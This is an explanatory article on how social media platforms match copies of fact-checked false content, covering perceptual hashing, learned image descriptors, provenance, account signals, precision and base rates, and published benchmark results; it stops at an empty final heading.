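# How platforms detect repeated and altered false content: copy matching, provenance marks and account signals, and how well they work

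## What platforms look for and how detection is measured

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube run automated systems that search for false or misleading posts, so they can add warnings to the posts, show them to fewer people or remove them. Researchers often separate misinformation, which people share by mistake, from disinformation, which people spread to deceive. They can rarely tell an author's intent from a single post, so studies that count false content usually count both together.

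People, rather than software, mostly judge whether a post is true. Professional fact-checkers assess some posts, and users assess others by writing community notes, which a platform shows once raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. The platform's own reviewers decide whether a post breaks its rules badly enough to remove. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and moving to community notes there. Fact-checkers' contracts elsewhere continue into 2026 with less money, according to press reports cited in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

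Software applies fact-checkers' verdicts to copies of the posts they have judged. Meta's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) reports that between 1 March and Election Day 2020 the company put warnings on more than 180 million pieces of content that people in the United States saw on Facebook. Fact-checkers cannot have read that many posts, so they must have judged a much smaller number, and Meta's systems found the copies.

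A platform can use software to settle three narrower questions in place of "is this true?":

- Is this post a copy of something that people have already judged? The system compares each upload with a matching bank, a stored set of fingerprints of judged content.
- Where did this file come from? The system reads its content provenance, meaning a signed record attached to the file or a watermark hidden in the pixels or sound.
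- How does this account behave? The system looks at when the account posts, how often, and which other accounts post the same things at the same time.

Only the copy check bears directly on whether a post is false, because it matches the post to content already judged false. The origin and account checks provide circumstantial evidence, and the platform still has to decide what that evidence means for the post.

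### One rumour in four forms

Each check works better on some kinds of falsehood than others. Suppose that during heavy rain a post falsely claims that a dam above a town has burst and that officials are hiding it. The rumour could take any of four forms.

- As an invented text claim, it is just a sentence. Typed words carry no file record, so the origin check has little to read. The copy check works if a fact-checker has already dealt with the rumour, but people will reword it, and the system then needs claim matching: finding posts that make the same claim in different words. Meta noted in 2020 that small changes can turn a false post into a true one, and "the dam has not burst" is only one word away.
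- As an altered image, it is a real photograph of the dam with a breach painted in. The copy check can find near-duplicates of the doctored picture, such as crops and screenshots. It can also go wrong here, since the untouched original looks almost the same and a loose match would put the warning on that too. A signed edit history would expose the change, provided that the editing software wrote one and it survived the upload.
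- As AI-made media, the picture or video shows a breach that no camera ever saw. This is where the origin check is most useful, because the generator may have left a watermark or a signed record. Such a mark establishes that software made the picture. It doesn't establish that the caption is false, and the same picture could honestly illustrate a leaflet on dam safety.
- As an out-of-context image, it is a genuine photograph of a different dam that failed years ago. Nothing in the pixels is wrong. The copy check can help by turning up an older posting of the same picture, and a provenance record might give the date. But the falsehood lies in the pairing of picture and caption, so a bank that stored the picture alone as "false" would also flag honest reports of the earlier disaster.

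The account check does not depend on the form the rumour takes. Forty accounts posting the dam rumour within the same minute would be a clue. The check has nothing to detect when a worried resident forwards it once, and ordinary people do a lot of the forwarding. *Duplicating Deceit* (Shafin and Carbunar, 2025) examined 5,493 accounts on X that had posted copies of falsehoods debunked by AltNews, an Indian fact-checking organisation. Only 44 of them, or 0.8%, looked like bots. That figure is probably low, because the study counted an account as a bot only when it scored above 0.9 on two measures, and because suspended and deleted accounts had already been excluded. However, only 254 accounts were dropped before the count for any reason, so even if all of them had been bots, the share would have been about 5%.

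In *AMMeBa* (2024), Dufour, Pathak and colleagues had human raters sort the claims in about 136,000 English-language fact-checks by type. In the most recent part of the data, about 80% of claims depended on a picture, video or recording. Among manipulated images, real pictures in a false context were the most common type, and AI-made content was rare until the spring of 2023. The data end in November 2023, so the findings on AI are out of date. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), professional fact-checkers examined widely viewed posts from October 2025 and found that AI-made items were 24% of the false content on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. The first study sampled what fact-checkers chose to write about and the second sampled what people watched, so comparing them gives a poor measure of how much AI-made content has grown, though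 it has almost certainly increased.

### How much false content is a repeat

Copy detection is worth building only if false content keeps coming back after someone has identified it as false. *Can WhatsApp benefit from debunked fact-checked stories to reduce misinformation?* (Reis and colleagues, 2020) reports an early measurement of this, based on WhatsApp messages from more than 400 public political groups in Brazil during the 2018 election and 4,200 in India during the 2019 election. The researchers searched these messages for 135 Brazilian and 205 Indian images that fact-checkers had found false. They used PDQ, a perceptual hash from Facebook, which computes a short string of bits from how an image looks, so that similar images get similar strings. They then separated each image's shares into those before and those after its first fact-check.

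In Brazil, 40.7% of the shares came after the images had been debunked, and in India 82.2% did. One picture with more than 1,000 shares raises the Indian figure, which is 71.7% without it. Both samples also over-represent images that are shared repeatedly, since fact-checkers tend to pick images that are already popular, and public political groups are not typical of WhatsApp.

Newer figures are lower, though they measure something different. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) found that fact-checkers had already dealt with 60 of the 158 misinformation posts found in group chats in India, 17 of 53 in Indonesia and 20 of 64 in Colombia, or between 31% and 38%. Some of these posts were health scares and alarms that fact-checkers had debunked every year since 2016.

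In the most recent measurement, *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) tracked claims from X to Bluesky, a smaller rival network. They started with notes that X users had rated helpful on posts from the last week of May 2026, excluded notes about pictures and videos, and grouped the rest into 340 distinct text claims. They searched for these claims on Bluesky over two weeks and found 140 of them, in 916 posts. A helpful note already existed on X when 47.8% of those posts appeared, and for the others a note arrived after a median of about half a day. The true amount of repetition is likely higher, because the annotators read at most 40 candidate posts per claim out of 12.8 million.

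Copying can be heavier within a single platform. Shafin and Carbunar started with 433 falsehoods and found 7,053 tweets containing them, about 16 per falsehood.

Fact-checkers repeat themselves much less often than people posting on platforms do. Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, turned each fact-checked claim into a descriptor, a list of numbers from a neural network that places similar items close together, and linked any two whose similarity passed a threshold. In the published version, *Lost in translation* (2025), which covers 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages, 10.26% of claims had been checked more than once, and 32.26% of those had been checked in more than one language. A low rate of repetition is to be expected, because one article can answer thousands of identical posts. The rate also depends on the threshold. In the 2023 version, the share of fact-checks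 with at least one match ranged from about 7% under a strict threshold to about 32% under a loose one.

All of this concerns falsehoods that someone had already judged. Copy matching cannot detect the others, because it has no verdict to match them against. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (2021) reports that only 12 of 119 widely shared WhatsApp texts from the 2019 Indian election matched an Indian fact-check from the same period. That share understates how well fact-checkers cover false texts, because many viral texts are true or make no checkable claim.

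### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four numbers describe how well a detector works. Take a system that looks for copies of known falsehoods, and call every other post innocent.

- Recall is the share of the copies that the system flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of the innocent posts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right.
- The base rate is the share of copies among all the posts that it checks.

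Recall and the false positive rate describe the detector. Precision also depends on the stream of posts, and this is where intuition tends to fail. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $b$ the base rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If a platform receives a billion uploads a day and one in 10,000 is a copy of a known falsehood, it receives 100,000 copies and 999.9 million other posts. This example compares two false positive rates for a detector with 90% recall.

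| | False positive rate of 1 in 10,000 | False positive rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies flagged | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Copies missed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 47.4% | 98.9% |

The detector in the left-hand column wrongly flags only one in 10,000 innocent posts, but more than half of its flags are wrong. Innocent posts outnumber copies by about 10,000 to one, so the detector makes roughly as many mistakes as there are copies to find. Precision depends on the ratio of the false positive rate to the base rate. If copies became a hundred times rarer, at one upload in a million, the better detector would find 900 of them a day but still flag about 1,000 innocent posts, and its precision would fall back to 47%.

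A larger matching bank requires a lower false match rate per comparison, because the system compares every upload with every entry and each comparison could produce a false match. With a million entries, and assuming the comparisons are independent, keeping false positives to one in a million uploads requires a false match rate of about one in a trillion per comparison.

The one in 10,000 figure is an assumption, and published prevalence figures cannot replace it. Science Feedback found false or misleading content in about 25% of its TikTok sample and about 1% of its LinkedIn sample. But the project searched by keyword for posts on five contested topics, such as health and migration, and sampled them in proportion to their views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000. The results therefore describe what people watch on those topics, while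 most uploads are about other things. Copies of falsehoods that have already been judged are also only part of all false content. Even the share of false content in what people watch on those topics is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the project's first wave, from spring 2025, and estimated TikTok's share at 20.1%, with a range of 17.9% to 22.6% from sampling error alone. Allowing for the choice of keywords and for errors by junior fact-checkers widened the range to 14.8% to 26.9%.

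A platform can trade recall against precision by changing a detector's threshold, the score at which it starts to treat two items as a match. When Twitter began showing notes on other tweets with the same picture, the company said its matching would "err on the side of precision" and would miss some copies, as quoted in Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*. Choosing between models involves the same trade-off. Arora and colleagues gave three OpenAI models 300 pairs of a note and a Bluesky post, half of which belonged together. GPT-5 Nano reached a recall of 88.7% and a precision of 75.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 64.7% and 96.0%. Arora and colleagues chose Sol because a false positive puts an irrelevant note on someone's post.

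Precision fell from 96.0% in the test to 72.6% when the researchers ran the whole system over 1.78 million Bluesky posts; in a sample of 186 matches, 135 were correct. The base rate accounts for most of the fall. Half of the test pairs belonged together, compared with only 7.7% of the candidate pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand. Putting Sol's test error rates and that lower base rate into the formula gives a predicted precision of about 67%, which is within the margin of error of the measured figure. A precision score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use.

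Measured precision also depends on who judges the matches. Two annotators reviewed those 186 matches separately and disagreed on about a quarter before discussing them. Based on their initial judgments, precision was about 63% if both had to call a match correct and 89% if one was enough.

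## Matching copies of images

Re-saving a picture changes nearly all the data in its file, even when nobody could see the difference. Comparing files exactly would therefore miss most copies, so platforms compare how pictures look. They use perceptual hashes, which a fixed algorithm computes, and learned descriptors, which a trained neural network produces.

### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

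Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) released PDQ in 2019 to let other companies and non-profits find abusive content and share fingerprints of it, according to its *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). Facebook's PDQ specification and the pkg.go.dev documentation for an open-source version describe the following steps.

1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
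2. It replaces each pixel's colour with a brightness, $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the red, green and blue values. The weights follow how bright each colour looks to a person.
3. It blurs the brightness values and shrinks them to a 64 × 64 grid. Each cell averages many pixels, so a slight shift or crop changes it little.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. It keeps the strengths of 256 broad patterns, a 16 × 16 block, and drops the rest.
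5. It finds the median of those 256 strengths, then writes 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for each of the others.

Copies of a picture get similar hashes because these steps discard what ordinary handling changes. Compression mostly alters fine detail, which steps 3 and 4 remove. Raising the contrast multiplies the strengths and their median by about the same factor, so step 5 produces nearly the same bits.

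The software also computes a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how much the brightness varies across the 64 × 64 grid. A nearly blank picture scores low. Its hash is close to useless because tiny differences decide which strengths fall above the median. Meta recommends discarding hashes with a quality below 50 and treating two hashes as a match if their Hamming distance is 31 or less.

Facebook's engineers modelled PDQ on pHash, an older method that also uses the cosine transform, according to VentureBeat's *facebook open sources image and video algorithms it uses to fight abuse* (2019). The usual version of pHash produces a 64-bit hash, and the difference in length between pHash and PDQ hashes matters a lot when a bank of hashes is large.

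### Random hashes stay apart, but real pictures collide

Suppose that every bit of an unrelated picture's hash were a fair coin flip. The distance $D$ between two PDQ hashes would then average 128 bits, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{256}/2 = 8$. A threshold of 32 lies 12 standard deviations below that average, and the probability of a chance match is

$$P(D \le 32) = 2^{-256}\sum_{k=0}^{32}\binom{256}{k} \approx 6 \times 10^{-37}$$

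Comparing a billion uploads a day with a bank of a million entries takes $10^{15}$ comparisons, but even at that volume the longer hash would effectively never produce a chance match. Unrelated 64-bit hashes differ by 32 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The same proportional threshold is 8 bits, which raises the probability of a chance match to about $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$. That would produce about 280,000 false matches a day, nearly three times the 100,000 true copies in the earlier example.

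McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, tested how well the coin-flip model fits real photographs by comparing about 50 million random pairs from a collection of a million Flickr photos. For PDQ, the average distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation 8.2, almost exactly as predicted. But the closest pair differed by only 10 bits, where the model predicts about 84. That pair may be one photo saved twice, since the researchers had removed only byte-identical files. In five further samples of 12.5 million pairs each, the closest pairs were 64 to 76 bits apart, compared with a predicted 86 or so. Unrelated photographs can therefore be closer than the model predicts, but these were not close enough to count as a match under Meta's threshold.

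Different pictures often get similar hashes when they share a layout. PDQ keeps only the broad pattern of light and dark, so two text cards with the same background and different words can get nearly the same hash. McKeown and Buchanan compared the hashes of unrelated photos before and after adding the same 30-pixel black border to each one. The average share of bits that differed between two photos fell from 49% to 43% for pHash and from 49% to 33% for Blockhash, which compares the brightness of blocks. PDQ was less affected, at 48%.

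Hashing assesses how similar images are, not what they depict, according to the *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. This is a serious problem for detecting misinformation. Facebook's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) shows a false post beside a nearly identical picture whose banner contains no false claim about the virus, and a hash can hardly tell the two apart.

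### What ordinary edits do to a hash

McKeown and Buchanan also edited 250,000 of the photos and compared each edited photo's hash with the original's. The table gives the average share of bits that changed. Meta's threshold for PDQ corresponds to about 12%. NeuralHash is a 96-bit hash from Apple that uses a neural network.

| Edit | PDQ | pHash | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
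| Enlarging by half | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Shrinking to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 7.2% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Adding a small logo in a corner | 10.3% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping 5% off each side | 32.6% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| Adding a black border | 39.5% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| Mirroring | 49.8% | 49.0% | 28.2% |
| (Unrelated pictures) | 50.0% | 49.0% | 49.7% |

Compressing or resizing a picture barely changes its PDQ hash, but PDQ fails to match a copy with a crop that most people would not notice. Cropping a picture or adding a border shifts every part of it relative to the grid, which changes nearly all the wave strengths. pHash separates cropped copies from unrelated pictures about as well as PDQ does, with a distance of 5.0 standard deviations compared with 5.4 for PDQ. pHash appears less affected by cropping, but its distances between unrelated pictures also vary more, so it needs a tighter threshold.

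Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations, using a distance threshold of 30. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched, as did most images with added text. An opaque logo a quarter as large as the picture's shorter side made PDQ miss just over half. Removing less than 5% of the picture was enough to prevent a match, and rotating it by more than about five degrees had a similar effect.

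Platforms can easily match flipped pictures and quarter turns by computing a PDQ hash for each of the eight possible orientations and comparing against all of them. Cropping is harder. Dalins and colleagues found that even with these extra hashes, the closest one to a cropped picture was about 57 bits away on average, so catching crops would take a threshold near 60, with many more false matches.

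### Training a network to recognise copies

A learned descriptor is usually a list of several hundred numbers produced by a neural network. Engineers train the network on edited pictures so that versions of the same picture get similar descriptors and different pictures get dissimilar ones.

Matatov, Naaman and Amir made 22 edited versions of each of 40,595 news photographs for *Dataset and Case Studies for Visual Near-Duplicates Detection* (2022). They built about 81,000 pairs of images from the same photograph and about 81,000 from different photographs. They chose different photographs that looked alike so that the neural network could not succeed on easy cases. After training, the network classified 97.3% of unseen pairs correctly. Half of those pairs were true matches, so this figure is a poor guide to precision in use.

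Researchers at Meta published a more refined method, SSCD. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, train it without human labels. The software takes a batch of $N$ pictures and makes two edited versions of each, with crops, flips, colour changes, blur, rotation, added text, emoji and compression. The network turns version $i$ into a descriptor $z_i$ of length 1, and the similarity of two versions is $s_{i,j} = z_i \cdot z_j / \tau$, where the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply differences count. If $i$ and $j$ come from the same picture, the loss for that pair is

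$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(s_{i,k})}$$

The loss is small when version $i$ is much more similar to its partner $j$ than to anything else in the batch. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which makes partners more similar to each other and less similar to the rest of the batch.

This part follows an earlier method, SimCLR, and it has a weakness for copy detection. It rewards only the right ranking: the partner must be nearer than the other pictures, at whatever distance that happens to be. A platform needs one threshold that works for every picture. Pizzi and colleagues therefore add a second term,

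$$L_{\text{spread}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \log \min_{j} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

where $j$ runs over versions of other pictures, so that only the nearest stranger counts. The logarithm makes the term very large when that stranger is close and nearly flat when it is distant, so training forces crowded descriptors apart. The total loss is the average of $\ell_{i,j}$ plus $\lambda L_{\text{spread}}$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

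As expected, raising $\lambda$ made the descriptors worse at sorting pictures into categories and better at finding copies, because a classifier should place photos of two different dogs close together and a copy detector should not. Pizzi and colleagues also blend pictures or paste parts of one into another during training, to imitate collages. An optional correction lowers the scores of pictures that resemble almost everything by subtracting each picture's similarity to a background collection. SSCD beat SimCLR's descriptors by 48 percentage points on the benchmark from the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge.

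In May 2020 Facebook said that SimSearchNet, a neural network built to find near-exact duplicates, was part of a matching system that ran on every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, or billions of images a day. The system compared them with databases that people had compiled for particular purposes, such as detecting COVID-19 misinformation. In April 2020 the company put warnings on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content based on about 7,500 fact-check articles, or roughly 6,700 warnings per article. The number of warnings that came from image matching is unknown.

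SimSearchNet++ followed in November 2020. Meta used self-supervised training, as with SSCD, and reported that the new system handled crops, blurs, screenshots and collages better. For pictures that contain text, it also uses optical character recognition to extract the words and verify the match, which addresses the problem of the harmless banner. Meta described the precision as very high but gave no figures for precision or recall, so outsiders cannot compare SimSearchNet++ with the published methods.

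### Finding a match without comparing every pair

When hashes are short and the bank is of moderate size, a computer can compare each new picture's hash with every hash in the bank. An open-source PDQ program takes about 20 milliseconds to check one picture against 10 million hashes on a suitable processor, according to its documentation on Lib.rs. At that speed, checking a billion uploads a day would keep about 230 processors busy.

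Learned descriptors need more storage. An SSCD descriptor has 512 numbers and takes up 64 times as much space as a PDQ hash. Platforms also need to search in the other direction, looking for copies among billions of older posts once a fact-checker has rated a picture. Both tasks need an index, which engineers build in advance so that each search checks only a small part of the collection.

When hashes are bit strings, a computer can find every stored hash within 31 bits of a new one without comparing the new hash with the whole collection. It splits each 256-bit hash into 16 pieces of 16 bits. If two hashes differ in at most 31 bits, at least one piece differs in at most one bit, because two or more differences in every piece would add up to at least 32. An index lists the stored hashes by the value of each piece. To search it, the computer looks up each piece of the new hash and the 16 values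 that differ from it in one bit, which makes 16 × 17 = 272 lookups. If a billion hashes were evenly spread, these would return about 4 million candidates for a full comparison, or 0.4% of the collection. Real hashes cluster, so the actual number is higher.

Descriptors need an approximate search method. The software sorts them into groups of neighbours, each with a central point. If a billion descriptors form 100,000 groups, a search compares the new picture with the 100,000 centres and then with the members of, say, the 50 nearest groups. That takes about 600,000 comparisons instead of a billion, but it lowers recall because the search misses any true copy in a group it skips. Matatov and colleagues used FAISS, Facebook's open library for such searches, in its exact mode.

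In the usual design, as Pizzi and colleagues describe it, the index produces a shortlist and a slower program then verifies each candidate, often by checking whether small distinctive details in both pictures line up. A strict threshold for the shortlist limits how many candidates the slower program has to check.

### Public tests from 2021 to 2026

Facebook's researchers released a public dataset, DISC21, for the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge. Pizzi and colleagues used a part of it with 1 million reference pictures and 50,000 query pictures, of which only 10,000 were copies of a reference. Another million pictures served for training. Software made some of the edits, but people made most of them by hand, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), so later researchers cannot reproduce them on other pictures.

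The organisers scored programs by micro average precision. Each program submitted pairs of query and reference images with a confidence for each pair, and the organisers ranked all the pairs in a single list. They computed precision and recall at every cut-off and took the area under the curve, so a perfect score was 1. A confident wrong answer for any of the 40,000 queries without a source lowered the score for the whole list. This makes micro average precision closer to a platform's problem than recall at rank one, which measures only how often the right original came first for the pictures that had one.

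The contest ran in two phases. In the first, according to *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026), competitors could test against half of the development queries as often as they liked, with the answers hidden. Tests against the final set were limited, so published papers report more results on the development half. Repeated testing lets researchers tune a method to those queries, so some caution about the development scores is sensible.

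The winning descriptor method compared each training picture with a large stored bank of other pictures' descriptors and corrected descriptors by subtracting those of unrelated look-alikes. Researchers still use the dataset. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) uses it to compare a newer network with SSCD and also reports recall at the single threshold that gives 90% precision.

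Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested old and new methods under one protocol in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They wanted to reconnect pictures with lost provenance records, which involves the same operation as matching a post to a fact-check. They filled a registry with 98,985 product photos, applied 35 edits to 2,000 of them and searched for the originals. They set each method's threshold so that about one in 10 million comparisons with unrelated pictures would produce a match. The second column below gives the share of edited pictures that each method matched correctly at that threshold, and the last column gives micro average precision on a part of DISC21.

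| Method | Copies found | DISC21 score |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2021 descriptor contest | 75.5% | 0.917 |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 0.795 |
| DINOv2-B, a general-purpose network | 65.0% | 0.460 |
| PDQ with flips and quarter turns | 54.6% | 0.367 |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 0.295 |
| pHash, 64 bits | 37.3% | 0.240 |

The methods rank in the same order on both datasets, but the gaps between them are much wider on DISC21, where the two leading methods had trained on pictures from the same source. The overall percentages depend on the mix of edits, which was harsher than in everyday sharing.

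All the methods handled compression, resizing and most colour changes almost perfectly. When a crop kept 70% of each side, PDQ ranked the right original first for none of the pictures, while DINOv2-S, a smaller DINOv2 network, did so for 91% and SSCD for 98%. PDQ also scored zero after a rotation of 15 degrees. Pasting the picture into another image was the hardest edit for every method. The best method found 18% of the originals when the picture was inside a screenshot template and 58% when it was at half size on top of another photo. The hashes found none in either case. A single descriptor summarises the whole frame, and most of the frame was now other content. Screenshots are among the most common ways to pass on a post, so this is probably the most serious gap in practice.

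The false matches came mostly from near-copies in the catalogue, such as the same artwork on phone cases for different models. Kazempourradi and colleagues had removed most of these before the main test. When they left them in and set the threshold so that 1% of unregistered pictures matched something, nine of the ten methods they retested found only 17% to 24% of copies, and the tenth found none. SSCD, one of the nine, dropped from 72.5% to 23.6%. How the registry treats variants mattered more than the choice of method. A bank of memes and news cards that reuse templates would probably have the same problem.

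Learned descriptors also match pictures that differ more from each other. In 216 tests with recoloured or otherwise changed versions of a registered photo, SSCD matched the changed version to the registered photo 139 times, PDQ 31 times and pHash 3 times. This helps a platform find altered copies, but it also raises the risk of labelling an untouched original, as with the doctored dam photo.

Verifying each match did not solve the problem of wrong matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues located distinctive points in both pictures and tested whether they lined up. Requiring 12 aligned points cut wrong matches by DINOv2-S from 180 to 104 in 26,820 searches, and lowered the share of copies found only from 61.2% to 60.4%. The remaining wrong matches shared most of their content with the registered picture, so the points lined up. Removing all the wrong matches in the calibration data required 278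 aligned points, which reduced the share of copies found to 20.6%.

The thresholds in this test are also far looser than a big platform could use. At one false match in 10 million comparisons, a bank of a million entries would produce, on average, one false match for every ten uploads. The smallest rate the test could measure was one in 100 million, and tightening the thresholds to reach it lowered recall by 1.5 percentage points for SSCD and 4.1 for DINOv2-S. Nobody has shown how much recall would remain at one in a trillion, the rate the earlier example required.

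The strictness of the matching threshold also explains some disagreement between studies. *Needle In A Haystack, Fast* (Vallez, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2022) recommended dHash, which records whether brightness rises or falls between neighbouring blocks, for large studies of online images. In the 2026 test, dHash found 31.3% of copies at a threshold that allowed 1% of unregistered pictures to match something, and none at the stricter threshold.

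### Deliberate evasion and forced collisions

The tests so far used edits that people make for ordinary reasons. PDQ's designers built it for images altered in this way, and they call such alterations "non-adversarial". Edits chosen to evade a matching system can succeed more often than ordinary ones, and several groups have measured how much more often.

Matching that requires identical hashes is the easiest to defeat. Apple's original plan to scan for child-abuse images with NeuralHash accepted only identical hashes, according to *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022). NeuralHash was the steadiest hash in McKeown and Buchanan's test, but only 1.2% of pictures kept an identical hash after the 5% crop, 3.7% after a small logo was added and 49.2% after heavy compression.

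Attackers can also alter a picture specifically to evade matching, in ways that people hardly see. McKeown and Buchanan summarise one such attack by Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, who tested PDQ, pHash and related hashes on more than a million images without relying on knowledge of how the hashes work internally. For every hash tested, the attack could make an altered picture's hash so different from the original's that any threshold loose enough to catch it would produce an unacceptable number of false positives.

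A looser threshold flags more innocent images. In the 2022 study of phone scanning, PDQ flagged 1% of innocent images when its limit was raised to 0.325, or about 83 bits. At a billion uploads a day, that rate would produce 10 million wrong flags, compared with 100,000 true copies in the earlier example. Even if the system caught every copy, only about 1% of its flags would be right.

Attackers can also alter an innocent picture until its hash matches that of a banned image. On a platform that labels misinformation, such a forced collision could put a warning on an honest picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite successful forced collisions against NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash for child-abuse images. They also cite researchers who reconstructed recognisable images from the hashes alone, so sharing a bank of hashes may reveal more than its owners intend.

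Defenders can undo simple changes before hashing, for instance by trimming borders and testing mirrored versions, and they can add new evasion tricks to the edits used in training. To catch forced collisions, they can compare the upload with the stored original, because an unrelated picture should share few aligned details with it. A secret key also helps. Kazempourradi and colleagues scrambled a descriptor with a secret random matrix and kept 256 bits, so that the result would mean nothing to someone without the key, but the share of copies found fell from 61.2% to 51.9%, partly because the shorter code holds less information.

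McKeown and Buchanan point to running a fixed hash and a learned one together as another defence. An earlier study by Dolhansky and Ferrer found that attacks designed for one kind work poorly against the other. The benefit depends on how the platform combines the results. If a match by either method is enough, an attacker must evade both, but the platform gets the false positives of both. Requiring both to match reduces false positives, but an attacker then needs to evade only one.

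## When the same picture makes a different claim

A matching system can attach a fact-check verdict to a picture it doesn't apply to. In July 2024, days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, people shared a doctored photograph in which the Secret Service agents around him seemed to smile. The doctored picture was correctly given a fact-check label, but Meta's software also put the label on the genuine photograph. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Kaplan (2024) wrote for Meta that the differences between the two pictures were subtle and that staff had worked quickly to correct the mistake. A stricter matching threshold would probably not have helped, since a few altered faces may change a hash no more than heavy compression does.

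The words on a picture can also change while its layout stays the same. *PIXELMOD* (Paudel, Ling and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 2020 US election, a picture with the words "Fraud. The Biggest Disgrace In Our History". A search by appearance typically also returns a lookalike in which Fox News projects a win for Joe Biden. Debunks cause similar trouble because fact-checkers usually reproduce the false picture, perhaps with a stamp across it, so the warning looks like another copy.

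In other cases the two files can be identical. Someone may pass on a satirist's mocked-up picture as news, or put a new caption on a real photograph. *MultiCaption* (Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) gives an example of a new caption. In May 2016 the Italian Navy released a picture of an overcrowded migrant boat sinking off Libya, and in 2023 people reposted it as a picture of a disaster off Greece. Comparing pixels more closely can distinguish a changed banner or a doctored face from the original, but it can't distinguish two identical files, so a system has to look at the caption or the surrounding post.

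### How often pictures mislead, and in what way

Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, examined 26,979 posts on X from January 2021 to January 2026. Each post had a picture and a user-written note that raters had not rejected as unhelpful. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, sorted the posts by how the picture misled.

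The most common kind was the "slanted picture", with more than 7,000 posts, over a quarter of the total. A slanted picture is genuine and correctly identified but doesn't support the post's conclusion, as when a photo of a small protest is presented as proof that a government is collapsing. Decorative pictures, which only illustrate a false text, came second, and out-of-context images came third. Fake pictures (AI-made, forged or staged) were about as common as edited photographs.

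So in the three most common kinds, the picture is usually genuine or irrelevant, and storing it in a matching bank would cause the same trouble as in the dam example. The mix also varies by subject. Posts about war rely heavily on out-of-context images. One presented an Indian MiG-29 that had crashed in Rajasthan in September 2024 as a Rafale jet that Pakistan had shot down. Posts about health and economics more often use pictures that consist mainly of false text, which text-reading software has a better chance of detecting.

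These counts are rough. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the model's labels and judged 79.3% of them correct, but they could see each label before judging it. When the model and a researcher labelled the same posts independently, they chose the same kind 49.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for two researchers. Small gaps in the ranking may therefore not be real, though large ones probably are.

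Borenstein and colleagues also applied their categories to an older sample, 3,629 items from 2022 and 2023 in AMMeBa, the 2024 collection of fact-checks. The categories ranked differently than on X. Out-of-context images dominated, as in the original AMMeBa study, and AI-made pictures were rarer. Part of the difference comes from selection, because fact-checkers choose what to check and this sample left out pictures that played no part in the deception. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the methods of deception have changed, except for AI-made pictures, which have clearly become easier to produce.

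### Comparing the words and objects inside a picture

The usual remedy for a changed banner is a second check after the visual match. Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts the words from both pictures, and the system drops the match if the words differ too much. Meta's image matching has included such a step since 2020.

Meta introduced another tool, ObjectDNA, at the same time. An ordinary descriptor summarises the whole frame, but ObjectDNA focuses on key objects and ignores the background. It can recognise an object from a flagged picture even after someone has cut it out and placed it in a new scene. This addresses a weakness of whole-frame methods, which did worst on this kind of edit in the 2026 test by Kazempourradi and colleagues.

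ObjectDNA also creates a new risk, because it adds matches where OCR removes them, and an object from a false picture can appear in an honest one. Meta combined the object match with an analysis of the text and sent the variations it found to fact-checkers for review, which is a sensible precaution. The company gave no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the fact-checkers agreed with the matches.

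### PIXELMOD, a worked case from 2020

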